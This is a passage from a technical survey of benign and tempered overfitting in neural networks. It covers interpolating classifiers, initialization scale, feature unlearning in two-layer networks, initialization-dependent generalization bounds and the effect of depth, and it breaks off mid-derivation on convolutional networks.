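| Buchholz | Fixed $d$, kernels with $d/2<s<3d/4$ | Minimum norm | Not benign |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | Fixed $d$, Sobolev spaces | Any with near-minimum norm | Not benign |
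| Haas and colleagues | Fixed $d\ge2$, ReLU tangent kernels of any depth | Gradient flow that fits a fixed share of the noise | Not benign |
| Haas and colleagues | Fixed $d$, smooth kernel plus narrow spikes | Minimum norm | Benign |
| Joshi and colleagues | $d=1$, two-layer ReLU, random inputs | Smallest weights | Catastrophic for squared error, tempered for $q<2$ |
| Joshi and colleagues | The same, evenly spaced inputs | Smallest weights | Tempered |

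### Classification

In classification with two classes, only the sign of the output counts, so a tall spike causes no more error than a short one of the same width. The usual measure is the clean error, the probability that the prediction differs from the label before noise is added. If each training label flips with probability $p$, overfitting is benign when the clean error goes to zero. Mallinar and colleagues call overfitting catastrophic only if the clean error reaches one half, the level of random guessing.

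That definition would count a rule as tempered even if it memorises the training set and predicts the same class everywhere else, which may be wrong on 30% of inputs. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, therefore call overfitting tempered only if the clean error shrinks to zero with $p$, and catastrophic if it can stay above a positive constant however small $p$ is.

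The paper itself studies a much older interpolator, which takes a vote of the training labels with weights $\|x-x_i\|^{-b}$. In any fixed dimension $d$, its overfitting can be tempered, benign or catastrophic, depending on $b$. The $i$-th nearest neighbour is at a distance proportional to $i^{1/d}$, so its weight is proportional to $i^{-b/d}$. If $b>d$, these weights have a finite sum and a handful of neighbours decide the vote. A flipped label then corrupts predictions in the region around it, and overfitting is tempered. Overfitting is benign only at $b=d$, where the sum grows without limit, like $1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots$, so more and more neighbours influence the vote and the flips average out. In the catastrophic case, $b<d$, distant examples outvote the near ones and the rule can miss the shape of the true function altogether.

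Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, analysed two-layer ReLU networks on a simple task in which the true label is always $+1$. Training on the logistic loss is guaranteed only to drive the weights towards a point that satisfies the first-order conditions of the maximum-margin problem, which is to find the smallest weights that fit every training label with a margin of at least 1. Even a poor solution can satisfy these conditions.

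With one input variable, any such solution has a clean error between about $p^5$ and $\sqrt p$, up to constants. If training reaches a local minimum of the margin problem, the clean error is proportional to $p$. This is because, when a flipped label has unflipped neighbours, the network's output rises linearly from $-1$ at the flipped point to $+1$ at the next one, so it is wrong on half of that gap.

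When the input dimension is high, the same networks overfit benignly. Kornowski and colleagues drew the inputs from a sphere and required $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$, up to logarithms, with $p$ below a constant and weights close to the maximum-margin solution. Inputs in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the network can't use one example to classify another. Without the bias terms, it would need a squared weight norm of order $n$ to handle the unflipped labels one at a time. If the biases make the output positive everywhere, it needs extra weights only for the roughly $pn$ flipped examples, which takes a smaller norm when $p$ is small. The margin problem therefore favours a positive constant with small exceptions, which is the true function plus memorised noise.

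This argument requires bias terms. Without them, a network of width two has a clean error of at least one half if even one training label is negative, and at any width $m$ the clean error is at least $2^{-m}$. Otherwise, width has almost no effect. The one-dimensional results hold at any width that allows a perfect fit. In experiments with 500 examples, networks with 50 and 3,000 hidden units had nearly the same errors, and a three-layer network behaved much like a two-layer one.

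Dimension mattered far more. As $d$ rose relative to $n$, the clean error fell gradually from being proportional to $p$ to nearly zero. With 500 examples, 10,000 dimensions were enough to bring the error close to zero, which is far fewer than the theorem requires, as $n^2$ is 250,000. With flip rates near one half, the error stayed well above zero even at 10,000 dimensions. In 2026, Karhadkar and colleagues still listed the range between fixed and very high dimension as open.

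In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study deep networks in moderate dimensions. Their networks are unusual in that the inputs and weights are 0 or 1, each unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its input exceeds a threshold, and there are at least 16 layers. The number of examples must be much larger than $d^2\log d$ and, for uniformly distributed inputs, much smaller than $2^{d/2}$. The true function is a small network of the same kind.

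An interpolating network can be chosen without gradient descent, for example by taking the network with the fewest weights or by drawing weights at random until a network fits every label. If each label is flipped independently with probability $p$, the error on new noisy labels tends to $2p(1-p)$ under both rules. This corresponds to an error of $p$ on clean labels, the same as for one-nearest-neighbour prediction. With 10% of labels flipped, the error on noisy labels is 18%, against 10% for the best classifier.

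A counting argument explains why the smallest network can't do terribly. Recording which of $n$ labels are flipped takes about $nH(p)$ bits, where $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Harel and colleagues constructed a network that stores the flips with about that many binary weights, so the smallest interpolator is one of roughly $2^{nH(p)}$ candidates. A given classifier with error $e$ fits all $n$ labels by luck with probability $(1-e)^n$. For any candidate to succeed by luck, $(1-e)^n$ can't be much smaller than $2^{-nH(p)}$, which gives

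$$e\le 1-2^{-H(p)}.$$

At $p=0.1$ the bound is 28%, and it holds even if the flips depend on the inputs. Independence brings the error down to 18%.

The random networks can have many more weights than examples. Setting one parameter can switch off an unneeded unit, after which its many incoming weights can take any value. The chance that a random network fits the data therefore falls with the number of units rather than the number of weights. The guarantee needs the hidden layers to be wider than about $n^{3/4}$ and the total number of units to be small compared with $n$. A version for ReLU networks has looser bounds.

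| Classification result | Setting | Interpolator | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzilai and colleagues | Fixed $d$ | Vote with weights $\|x-x_i\|^{-b}$ | Benign at $b=d$, tempered above, catastrophic below |
| Kornowski and colleagues | $d=1$, two-layer ReLU | Local minimum of the margin problem | Tempered, clean error of order $p$ |
| Kornowski and colleagues | $d$ at least of order $n^2$, two-layer ReLU | Near the maximum margin | Benign |
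| Kornowski and colleagues | Two ReLU units without biases | Any | Catastrophic |
| Harel and colleagues | $d^2\log d\ll n\ll2^{d/2}$, threshold units, $L\ge16$ | Smallest or random | Tempered, clean error $p$ |

Ordinary image classifiers show the same proportional pattern. Mallinar and colleagues trained large residual networks to a perfect fit on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photo dataset with some labels flipped. Test error on clean labels rose with the flip rate. As the training set grew, this relationship approached a nearly straight line with a slope of about one, as it would for one-nearest-neighbour prediction.

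On photographs of house numbers, the clean error of networks that stopped training early fell towards zero as the training set grew, but that of networks trained to a perfect fit did not. Park and colleagues give one reason why stopping early works so well for squared loss. With a fixed kernel, gradient flow needs a training time of at least order $n$ to fit any fixed share of the noise. A larger training set therefore gives the network more time to learn the signal before it begins to memorise the noise.

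## How does initialization change the excess risk of nonlinear networks?

A large random initialization usually raises the excess risk of nonlinear networks, as it does for fully connected linear ones. A small initialization helps mainly before the network fits the noise. It can bring the excess risk close to zero partway through training, but much of that gain may be gone by the time the network fits the training data perfectly. One specially designed initialization makes overfitting benign in a fixed dimension, although the proof requires an enormous width.

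### A ReLU network with a small first or last layer

Chatterji and Long repeated their linear-network simulation with three-layer ReLU networks of width 50. They drew 500 examples with 10 independent Gaussian inputs and three outputs, and added noise of variance 1 to each output. The true function was a two-layer ReLU network with random weights. Its width is 50 in the figure caption but 10 in the section on experimental details, so the caption may give the width of the trained networks by mistake. As before, they started the middle layer at the identity, varied the initial scale of one outer layer while giving the entries of the other variance 1, and trained to a near-perfect fit.

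The excess risk rose with the first layer's scale $\alpha$, but the last layer's scale $\beta$ had little effect. In the linear simulation, the excess risk rose with both scales.

The asymmetry in excess risk must arise during training, because the size of the starting function can't explain it. A ReLU leaves nonnegative numbers unchanged, so a middle layer that starts at the identity has no effect at first, and the network computes $W_3\,\phi(W_1x)$. Halving either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ halves this function. A network with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=1$ therefore has the same distribution of starting functions as one with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

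The explanation for linear networks doesn't apply either. In linear networks, the harm comes from the part of the first layer orthogonal to the training inputs, but here that part is zero because the 500 examples span all 10 input dimensions. The ReLU network can still fit the data in many ways, since it has 3,150 weights for 1,500 training labels.

A more likely explanation is that the two scales determine which layer does most of the learning. If $\alpha$ is small and $\beta=1$, the first-layer weights soon change by many times their starting size, so the data determine which directions the hidden units respond to. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta$ is small, the last layer does most of the early learning, while the hidden units roughly keep their random directions. This fits Kunin and colleagues' finding that ReLU networks can learn features faster when the early layers learn faster than the late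 ones. The simulation didn't measure how far each layer moved, so this remains a guess.

### Learning the signal first and the noise later

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, follow the excess risk through the whole of training. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\phi(w_i^\top x),$$

where every $w_i$ keeps length 1 and every $a_i$ starts at the same value $a_0$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the true function depends on only one hidden direction $u$, so that $y=g(u^\top x)+\varepsilon$. Gradient flow trains both layers. The limit takes $n$ and $d$ to infinity together and then lets the width grow, while $n/(md)$, the number of examples per first-layer weight, stays fixed. In most of their examples this ratio is 0.3.

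They compare two initializations. If $a_0$ is constant, the network's initial output is of order $1/\sqrt m$, as in mean-field scaling. If $a_0=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, the initial output is of order 1, as in the NTK scaling that leads to lazy training.

Even for two layers, these dynamics are too complicated to solve directly, so Montanari and Urbani use an approximation. Each training error $y_i-f(x_i)$ is a random function of the weights, because the example is random. They replace these $n$ functions with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Dynamical mean-field theory, a technique from statistical physics, then gives equations for a few quantities, such as the size of the $a_i$ and the alignment $w_i^\top u$. These equations are exact in the limit for the Gaussian version and approximate for real networks, but they closely matched Montanari and Urbani's simulations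 of two-layer networks with 200 inputs trained by stochastic gradient descent.

With a constant $a_0$, training has three phases. In the first, at times of order 1, the neurons turn towards $u$, and the training and test errors fall together. If the true function is a single neuron of the same type as those in the network, the excess risk tends to zero in this phase. The second phase is a long plateau, during which the test error stays roughly constant, the training error falls slowly and the second-layer weights grow. In the third, once the time reaches order $m$, the training error goes to zero, the test error rises, and the neurons lose their alignment with $u$. Montanari and Urbani call this last phase "feature unlearning".

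### Why the second layer has to grow

A network can fit noise only if its output correlates with the noise. A single neuron has $d$ adjustable input weights, so across $n$ examples its output can have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{d/n}$ with random labels. A 1996 theorem of Bartlett extends this to the whole network. The correlation can be at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the average size of the $a_i$. Fitting pure noise of variance $\sigma^2$ exactly requires a correlation of $\sigma$ on this scale, so the average size of the $a_i$ must be at least of order

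$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac nd}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{md}}\,\sqrt m .$$

With $\sigma=0.3$, $n/(md)=0.3$ and the unknown constant set to 1, this is 1.6 for 100 neurons and 16 for 10,000. A network whose $a_i$ start at 1 therefore has to increase them before it can interpolate.

A rough calculation also gives the time this takes. In Montanari and Urbani's time units, gradient flow changes $a_i$ at a rate of $n/(md)$ times the average product of neuron $i$'s output and the training errors. While the network still has signal to learn, this average is of order 1, so the weights adjust within a time of order 1. When only noise remains, the average is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ when $n/(md)$ is fixed. At a speed of order $1/\sqrt m$, the weights need a time of order $m$ to reach a size of order $\sqrt m$.

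Wider networks overfit later. In an experiment with pure-noise labels, Montanari and Urbani plotted $a/\sqrt m$ against $t/m$ for several widths $m$, and the curves nearly coincided.

However, the comparison holds $n/(md)$ fixed, so a network that is ten times wider is also trained on ten times as many examples. The rough calculation gives a learning time of order $md/n$ and an overfitting time of order $m$, which is longer by a factor of $n/d$, regardless of width. So by this estimate, widening a network without adding data would slow learning and overfitting by the same factor, and would not lengthen the plateau relative to the learning phase.

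### What the network loses when it fits the noise

At the end of training, the $a_i$ are of order $\sqrt m$ and the alignment $v=w_i^\top u$ has fallen to order $1/\sqrt m$. The network's overlap with the degree-$k$ part of the true function is proportional to $a\,v^k$, which is of order 1 for the linear part, $1/\sqrt m$ for the quadratic part and $1/m$ for the cubic part. A wide network that has fitted the noise therefore keeps only the linear part of what it learned.

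In one of Montanari and Urbani's examples, the true function is a single neuron. The linear part of its output has variance 0.9, and the nonlinear part has variance $1/6$. Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 1.07, and the best linear predictor gives 0.17. With a small initialization, the excess risk falls to nearly zero in the first phase of training, but it rises back to at least 0.17 by the time the network fits the training data perfectly.

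From a large start, $a_0=\gamma_0\sqrt m$, the network skips feature learning. Within a time of order $1/m$, the first-layer weights move by about $1/\sqrt m$, and the network learns the best linear approximation to the true function. The weights then move much further, but at right angles to $u$, so the training error falls while the test error stays the same. The excess risk on this plateau is

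$$N_f+\gamma_0^2\,N_\phi ,$$

where $N_f$ is the variance of the nonlinear part of the true function and $N_\phi$ is that of the nonlinear part of a neuron's output. The second term comes from the random starting function. As in linear networks, training corrects it at the training inputs but leaves part of it everywhere else. In the example, $N_f=N_\phi=1/6$, which gives these values:

| Starting scale $\gamma_0$ | close to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
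|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk on the plateau | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

At $\gamma_0=3$ the network does worse than one that always predicts zero.

The rest of training depends on whether $\gamma_0$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma^*$, the smallest value at which gradient flow can fit the labels without enlarging the second layer. Above the threshold, the network reaches a perfect fit on the plateau, and the table gives its final excess risk. Below it, the second layer grows until $a/\sqrt m$ reaches about $\gamma^*$, over a time of order $m$, and the excess risk rises to roughly the formula's value at $\gamma^*$. Networks that start with a constant $a_0$ appear to end at about the same point. This is because the second layer grows so slowly that everything else has time to adjust, so the errors at each moment are nearly what they would be if the second layer were frozen at its current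 size.

In this model, every initialization below the threshold leads to roughly the same excess risk at a perfect fit. A small initialization keeps its advantage only if training stops early. This may partly explain why the scale of the last layer hardly mattered in Chatterji and Long's ReLU simulation, which also ran to a perfect fit. But that simulation had only 10 inputs, far from the limit that the theory describes.

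Montanari and Urbani proved two parts of this account for real networks. First, the second-layer weights grow at most linearly in time, and with a bounded activation function the gap between test and training error is at most a constant times $(1+t)^2/\sqrt m$. The gap therefore stays small until $t$ is of order $m^{1/4}$, which is 10 for 10,000 neurons, whereas the predicted overfitting time is of order 10,000. Second, the network follows the equations of the first phase up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. The evidence for the length of the plateau and the loss of features comes from the Gaussian approximation, numerical solutions and simulations. Functions of several hidden directions would need a longer time scale, and Montanari and Urbani left the full analysis of these to later work.

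In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) found a similar separation of speeds in infinitely wide two-layer networks trained with large-batch stochastic gradients. The first layer aligns with the signal quickly while the second layer changes slowly, and the direction of the slow change determines whether the network later loses its features. A strong main nonlinear term in the data causes this loss of features, and the initial scale of the second layer can mitigate it.

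### Starting neurons on tiny caps

In Montanari and Urbani's networks, the same neurons learn the signal and fit the noise, and fitting the noise undoes what they learned. Park and colleagues choose the starting weights so that some neurons learn the signal and others fit the noise.

They study two-layer ReLU networks with inputs uniform on the unit sphere in a fixed dimension $d\ge2$. Training changes the hidden weights and biases, while each output weight stays fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$. A tiny fraction $p$ of the neurons start with ordinary Gaussian weights. Each of the others starts with a randomly chosen centre on the sphere and a bias that makes it active only on a small cap around that centre. Every neuron is paired with another that has the same hidden weights and the opposite output sign, so the network starts at the zero function.

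Each cap covers a fraction of the sphere of order $1/n^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The fraction scales this way because $n$ examples form about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the caps must be small enough that probably no two training inputs share one. With 1,000 examples on an ordinary sphere ($d=3$), the caps have a radius of about 0.00005 and each covers less than a billionth of the surface.

If no two training inputs share a cap, the local neurons act on each example separately. The tangent kernel matrix on the training inputs is then

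$$K=p\,(G+\rho I),$$

where $G$ is the kernel matrix of the ordinary neurons and $\rho$ depends on $p$ and the size of the caps. This has the same form as the sum of a smooth kernel and a narrow one that Haas and colleagues used, so training ends at the same split into ridge regression, with total penalty $\rho$, and spikes. Here the two parts come from the starting weights of a standard ReLU network.

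Along a direction in the space of training labels where $G$ has eigenvalue $g$, gradient flow fits the labels at a rate proportional to $g+\rho$, and the ordinary neurons end up with a share $g/(g+\rho)$ of the fit. A smooth signal lies mostly in directions with large $g$, so the ordinary neurons learn it early. Most of the noise lies in directions with small $g$, so gradient flow fits it more slowly, and it goes into the spikes.

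If the labels are between $-1$ and $1$, the average squared size of the spikes at a new input is at most $n$ times the fraction of the sphere that one spike can cover. With $n=1{,}000$ examples and $d=3$, this bound is about 0.00001.

The remaining error is that of ridge regression with the ordinary neurons. If the true function belongs to the function space of their kernel, its expected squared error is at most about

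$$\frac{\rho}{n}\,\|f^*\|^2+\frac{3\sigma^2}{\rho},$$

where the norm is that of the function space. Choosing $\rho=\sqrt n$ makes both terms of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples they are $0.01\|f^*\|^2$ and $0.03\sigma^2$.

The theorem covers finite networks. For any fixed distribution with bounded labels, the training error and the excess risk both go to zero in probability as $n$ grows. Both are small at every sufficiently late time, and the weights converge to those of an interpolating network whose excess risk also goes to zero. The starting weights, width and training time depend only on $n$ and $d$, so they can be chosen without knowing the noise level or the true function.

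Haas and colleagues proved that very wide lazy ReLU networks with ordinary random starting weights never overfit benignly in a fixed dimension, so benign overfitting in this setting depends on the choice of starting weights.

However, the network must be very wide. With 1,000 examples, $d=3$ and $\rho=n^{1/4}$, only about one neuron in four billion is ordinary, so a network needs billions of neurons to contain any. The proof requires a width that is polynomial in $n$, but of high degree. With $\rho=\sqrt n$, the width is of order $n^8$ for $d\ge5$ and $n^{10}$ for $d=3$, up to logarithms. For 100 examples and $d\ge5$, that is $10^{16}$ neurons before any constants. These widths are sufficient, and Park and colleagues leave open how far they can be reduced.

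Training is also slow, taking time of order $n^3$ up to logarithms. Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, and only about one neuron in $n^2$ is active at it, so the network fits each spike at a rate of order $1/n^3$.

In a numerical illustration, Park and colleagues computed the training of the infinitely wide limit with $d=3$, a linear true function and noise variance $1/16$. As $n$ rose from 250 to 4,000, the average excess risk late in training fell from $0.143\sigma^2$ to $0.0055\sigma^2$.

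The theorem assumes uniform inputs on a sphere, a single hidden layer, and gradient flow, which has no step size. It also describes lazy training, and the narrow spikes that store noise are present at initialization rather than learned. Park and colleagues leave open whether such local neurons could develop during training from an initialization that doesn't depend on $n$.

### What a bound based on distance from the start guarantees

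Another approach bounds the error of any network in terms of how far training has moved it. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, do this for two-layer networks whose activation function has a bounded slope. Let $v_j$ be the output weight of neuron $j$ and $w_j(0)$ its starting input weights. For a network with one output, they measure the distance by

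$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^m|v_j|\,\|w_j-w_j(0)\|.$$

For inputs of length 1, the gap between test and training loss is then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{\|v\|}{n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{i=1}^n\phi\big(w_j(0)^\top x_i\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term depends on how strongly the hidden units respond before training, so larger initial weights in the first layer weaken the guarantee. Lei and Xie note that with Kaiming initialization, a common way of scaling random weights, summing over the hidden units at initialization doesn't make this term grow with the width. The second term depends only on how far the weights move from their initial values.

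Earlier bounds used the product of the total distance the first layer moves and the norm of the last layer. This product is never smaller than $\kappa$ and can be much larger. For example, suppose 10,000 neurons have output weights of $0.01$ each, and training moves a single neuron by a distance of 1. The product is then 1, while $\kappa$ is 0.01. Lei and Xie also proved a lower bound on the complexity of the class of networks within a given distance of the initialization. It matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, so a sharper guarantee would need more information than the distance.

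They tested the bound on two tasks, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 and airplanes from cars. The networks had up to 262,144 hidden units. For the digits, the largest network had over 200 million weights and was trained on 13,007 images. The loss can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Their bound stayed below 1 in every setting, and none of the earlier bounds they compared did.

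But this kind of bound can't show that overfitting is benign. Suppose 10% of labels are random flips and a network fits every training label with a large margin. Its training loss is zero, but its loss on new noisy labels is at least 0.1 because the flips are unpredictable. Any valid bound on the gap between the two losses must therefore be at least 0.1, however many examples there are. To show that the excess risk vanishes, the bound would have to converge to exactly the noise level, and a bound with unknown constants and logarithms can't do that.

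The guarantee is therefore most useful for networks that have learned the signal without fitting much noise. That was the case in the experiments, where training stopped once the training error fell below 10% or after a fixed number of passes over the data. Lei and Xie study classification with losses whose slope is bounded, so their theorem doesn't cover squared error in regression.

### The same rates for diagonal and quadratic networks

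Diagonal linear networks reach sparse solutions from a small initialization. A quadratic network, whose activation function squares its input, similarly tends toward low-rank solutions. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* that the two kinds of network share most of their excess-risk rates.

They analyse the weights that minimise the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, $\mu$ times the sum of squared weights, rather than following training from a particular start. In a two-layer diagonal network, the coefficient of input $i$ is $\theta_i = a_iw_i$, and the smallest value of $a_i^2+w_i^2$ for a given $\theta_i$ is $2|\theta_i|$. Weight decay on the layers is therefore an $\ell_1$ penalty on the coefficients.

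A quadratic network computes $x^\top Sx$ minus a constant, where $S$ is a matrix proportional to $W^\top W$. The sum of squared weights is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of $S$, known as its nuclear norm. Penalising this norm favours matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues, as the $\ell_1$ penalty favours vectors with few nonzero entries.

The inputs are Gaussian with equal variances, the labels are noisy, and the width is at least $d$. The true function contains features of decreasing strength. In the diagonal case, the $i$-th coefficient has a typical size proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>1/2$, and in the quadratic case the same holds for the $i$-th eigenvalue. Define the effective sample size

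$$N=\begin{cases}n&\text{for a diagonal network},\\ n/d&\text{for a quadratic network}.\end{cases}$$

With the best weight decay, both networks have an excess risk of order

$$N^{-1+1/(2\gamma)}\qquad\text{for }1\ll N\ll d^{2\gamma},$$

up to logarithms in the diagonal case. For larger $N$ the rate is $d/N$. These are the best rates that any method can achieve on these problems.

In a diagonal network, each feature is one number, which $N$ examples determine with a squared error of about $1/N$. Only features with squared strength $i^{-2\gamma}$ above $1/N$ stand out from the noise, and there are about $N^{1/(2\gamma)}$ of them. Each contributes an error of about $1/N$, and the weaker features that the network misses add a similar amount in total, which gives the rate. In a quadratic network, each feature is an eigenvalue together with a direction in $d$ dimensions. This takes about $d$ numbers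 to describe, so each feature needs $d$ times as many examples, which explains the division by $d$.

For example, with $\gamma=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, a network can recover about 100 features and has an excess risk of order 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, the diagonal network needs 10,000 examples to reach this risk, and the quadratic network needs 10 million.

The correspondence breaks down when the networks fit the noise. If the weight decay is very weak and $N$ is well below $d$, the excess risk gains an extra term. It is of order $1/\log(d/N)$ for the diagonal network and $(N/d)^{2/5}$ for the quadratic one. Setting the unknown constants to 1 gives:

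| $N/d$ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal network | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Quadratic network | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

Sparse interpolators absorb noise poorly in linear regression because of the same slow logarithmic decay. The quadratic network does better because it spreads the noise over many small eigenvalues. For both networks, overfitting is benign if $N$ goes to infinity while $N/d$ goes to zero. For the quadratic network, $n$ must therefore grow faster than $d$ but slower than $d^2$.

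When $N$ is close to $d$, the excess risk peaks at order $\mu^{-2/3}$, so it becomes very large as weight decay weakens. Weight decay of about $\sqrt{N/d}$, up to logarithms, avoids both the peak and the extra term.

Defilippis and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the trained quadratic network are those of the true matrix plus random noise, shifted down by the penalty, with negative values set to zero. A few large eigenvalues stand apart and represent learned features, while the rest form a continuous bulk of fitted noise. The network's error comes from this noise and from true features it misses because they are too weak to rise above the bulk. As $N$ approaches $d$, the network learns more features, but the excess risk still rises because the bulk contributes increasing error.

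These results come from equations that mathematicians have proved only for a fixed ratio $N/d$ and a fixed weight decay. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that the equations hold much more widely, and their simulations with 100 to 800 inputs closely matched the equations' predictions.

The link to initialization is also incomplete, because the analysis covers only the global minimum. For diagonal networks, letting either the weight decay or the initialization scale go to zero leads to the sparse interpolator. For matrix models like the quadratic network, Chatterji and Long cite conditions under which gradient flow reaches the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, but they also cite work suggesting that no norm may fully describe the implicit bias of training.

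In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) follow the training dynamics of quadratic networks whose width $N$ is proportional to $d$, trained on a number of samples proportional to $d^2$. They use a physics-based method similar to that of Montanari and Urbani. With noisy labels and a penalty on the squared weights, they also found double descent.

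## When can depth lower the excess risk?

Depth lowers the excess risk when it makes training favour functions that resemble the true one. For very wide networks in the lazy regime, extra fully connected layers hardly do this, and extra linear layers do not reduce the effect of fitted noise on predictions. Depth helps in more specific cases, such as convolutional networks on images, low-rank targets, and functions that change smoothly in some places and abruptly in others. In each case, either the labels are clean or a penalty keeps the network from fitting the noise.

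### Very wide ReLU networks

In the lazy regime, depth can change the excess risk only by changing the tangent kernel. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, worked out how the kernel changes for fully connected ReLU networks with inputs on the unit sphere. There the kernel depends only on the inner product $u=x^\top x'$. Define

$$p_0(u)=1-\frac{\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad p_1(u)=\frac{u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

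For a ReLU unit with random weights, $p_0$ is twice the probability that the unit is active on both inputs, and $p_1$ is twice the average product of its two outputs. Starting from $H_1=K_1=u$, each further layer gives

$$H_\ell=p_1(H_{\ell-1}),\qquad K_\ell=K_{\ell-1}\,p_0(H_{\ell-1})+H_\ell,$$

and $K_L$ is the tangent kernel of a network with $L$ weight layers.

Bietti and Bach proved that the decay rate of the eigenvalues depends only on the kernel's behaviour when two inputs nearly coincide or point in opposite directions. If the inputs are a small angle $\omega$ apart, the recursion gives

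$$\frac{K_L}{L}\approx 1-\frac{(L-1)\,\omega}{2\pi}.$$

At every depth the kernel has a kink at $\omega=0$, and extra layers only make it steeper. At an angle of $\omega=0.1$ radians, the kernel has dropped by 1.6% with two layers and about 14% with ten. Because the type of kink doesn't change with depth, the $i$-th eigenvalue falls like $i^{-d/(d-1)}$ at any depth. Bietti and Bach conclude that depth plays "essentially no role" for these networks in kernel regimes.

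For eigenvalues that fall like $i^{-a}$, fitting the noise adds roughly $(a-1)\sigma^2$ to the excess risk. When all layers are trained, this is $\sigma^2/(d-1)$ at any depth. The choice of which layers to train matters more than depth. Training only the last layer gives the smoother kernel $H_L$, whose eigenvalues fall like $i^{-(d+2)/(d-1)}$. The same estimate is then $3\sigma^2/(d-1)$, again at any depth. In 11 dimensions, that is about $0.3\sigma^2$ instead of $0.1\sigma^2$.

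For nearby inputs, the kernel of a deep network looks like a Laplace kernel with bandwidth $2\pi/(L-1)$, so adding layers steepens the kink somewhat as narrowing the bandwidth would. At a given sample size, this can raise or lower the excess risk by a constant factor, but it can't make interpolation benign in a fixed dimension.

A third layer clearly helps in one case, when the network has no bias terms. The two-layer kernel is then $u$ plus an even function of $u$, so a two-layer network in this regime cannot learn a target such as $x_1x_2x_3$, however much data it has. Adding a third layer fixes this, but so does adding bias terms to the two-layer network.

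### The same rate at a larger width

The kernel describes networks of infinite width. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, proved a matching result for deep ReLU networks of finite width. Suppose the inputs are uniform on the sphere and the true function belongs to the kernel's function space. If gradient descent stops at the right time, the excess risk is at most of order

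$$n^{-d/(2d-1)},$$

up to logarithms. In three dimensions this is $n^{-0.6}$, so a hundred times as much data divides the bound by about 16. Kernel methods reach the same rate, and no method can beat it on every function that meets the assumptions. Depth could therefore improve the rate only for targets with some further structure.

In three dimensions and for large $n$, the proof of this theorem requires a width of at least order $L^{14}n^9$, where $L$ is the number of trained hidden layers. With 100 examples, $n^9$ is already $10^{18}$, and doubling the depth multiplies the required width by about 16,000. These widths are sufficient for the theorem, but they are not estimates of the width a network needs in practice.

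*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, covers smooth activation functions such as tanh. The rate is the same, and in three dimensions a width of order $n^3$ suffices at fixed depth. But both the required width and the upper bound on the excess risk contain a factor $C^L$, which grows exponentially with depth. An upper bound that grows with depth doesn't show that deeper networks do worse.

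Both theorems assume that the units of the last hidden layer are paired at initialization so that the network starts at the zero function, as in Park and colleagues' work. The pairing also cancels the initial gradients of all the earlier layers. In the wide limit, the tangent kernel therefore contains only the last hidden layer's contribution, and the earlier layers act as fixed random features. Depth is unlikely to help much under those conditions.

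The same authors trained networks with smooth, tanh-type activations and widths from 64 to 512 on five-dimensional inputs, using a target with linear and quadratic terms. As the width grew, the test error approached that of gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel. The authors leave guarantees for networks that learn features as an open problem.

These rates require early stopping. In three dimensions, gradient descent stops after about $n^{0.6}$ steps, whereas fitting a fixed share of the noise takes order $n$ steps. The good rate comes from regularisation, and depth does not contribute to it.

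### Convolutional networks have a best depth

Convolutional layers are different because each one slides a small filter across the image, combining nearby pixels. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021) studied the effect of depth on test risk, first in experiments and then in a linear model.

In one study, residual networks with up to 100 layers were trained with squared loss on 25,000 photos from CIFAR-10, and all reached near-zero training loss. At each of three widths, the test loss first fell with depth and then rose. Earlier studies that found steady gains from depth had not trained to a perfect fit, which may explain the disagreement. One weakness is that every depth used the same training recipe, which may suit some depths better than others.

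The second experiment avoids this problem by using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. Kernel regression without a penalty always fits the data exactly and involves no learning rate. On 500 pictures of planes and trucks, the test error was again lowest at an intermediate depth.

The linear model shows why. Without activation functions, the tangent kernel after $D$ convolutional layers is $x^\top\Theta_Dx'$ for some matrix $\Theta_D$, and the resulting interpolator is

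$$\hat\theta_D=\Theta_DX^\top\big(X\Theta_DX^\top\big)^{-1}y.$$

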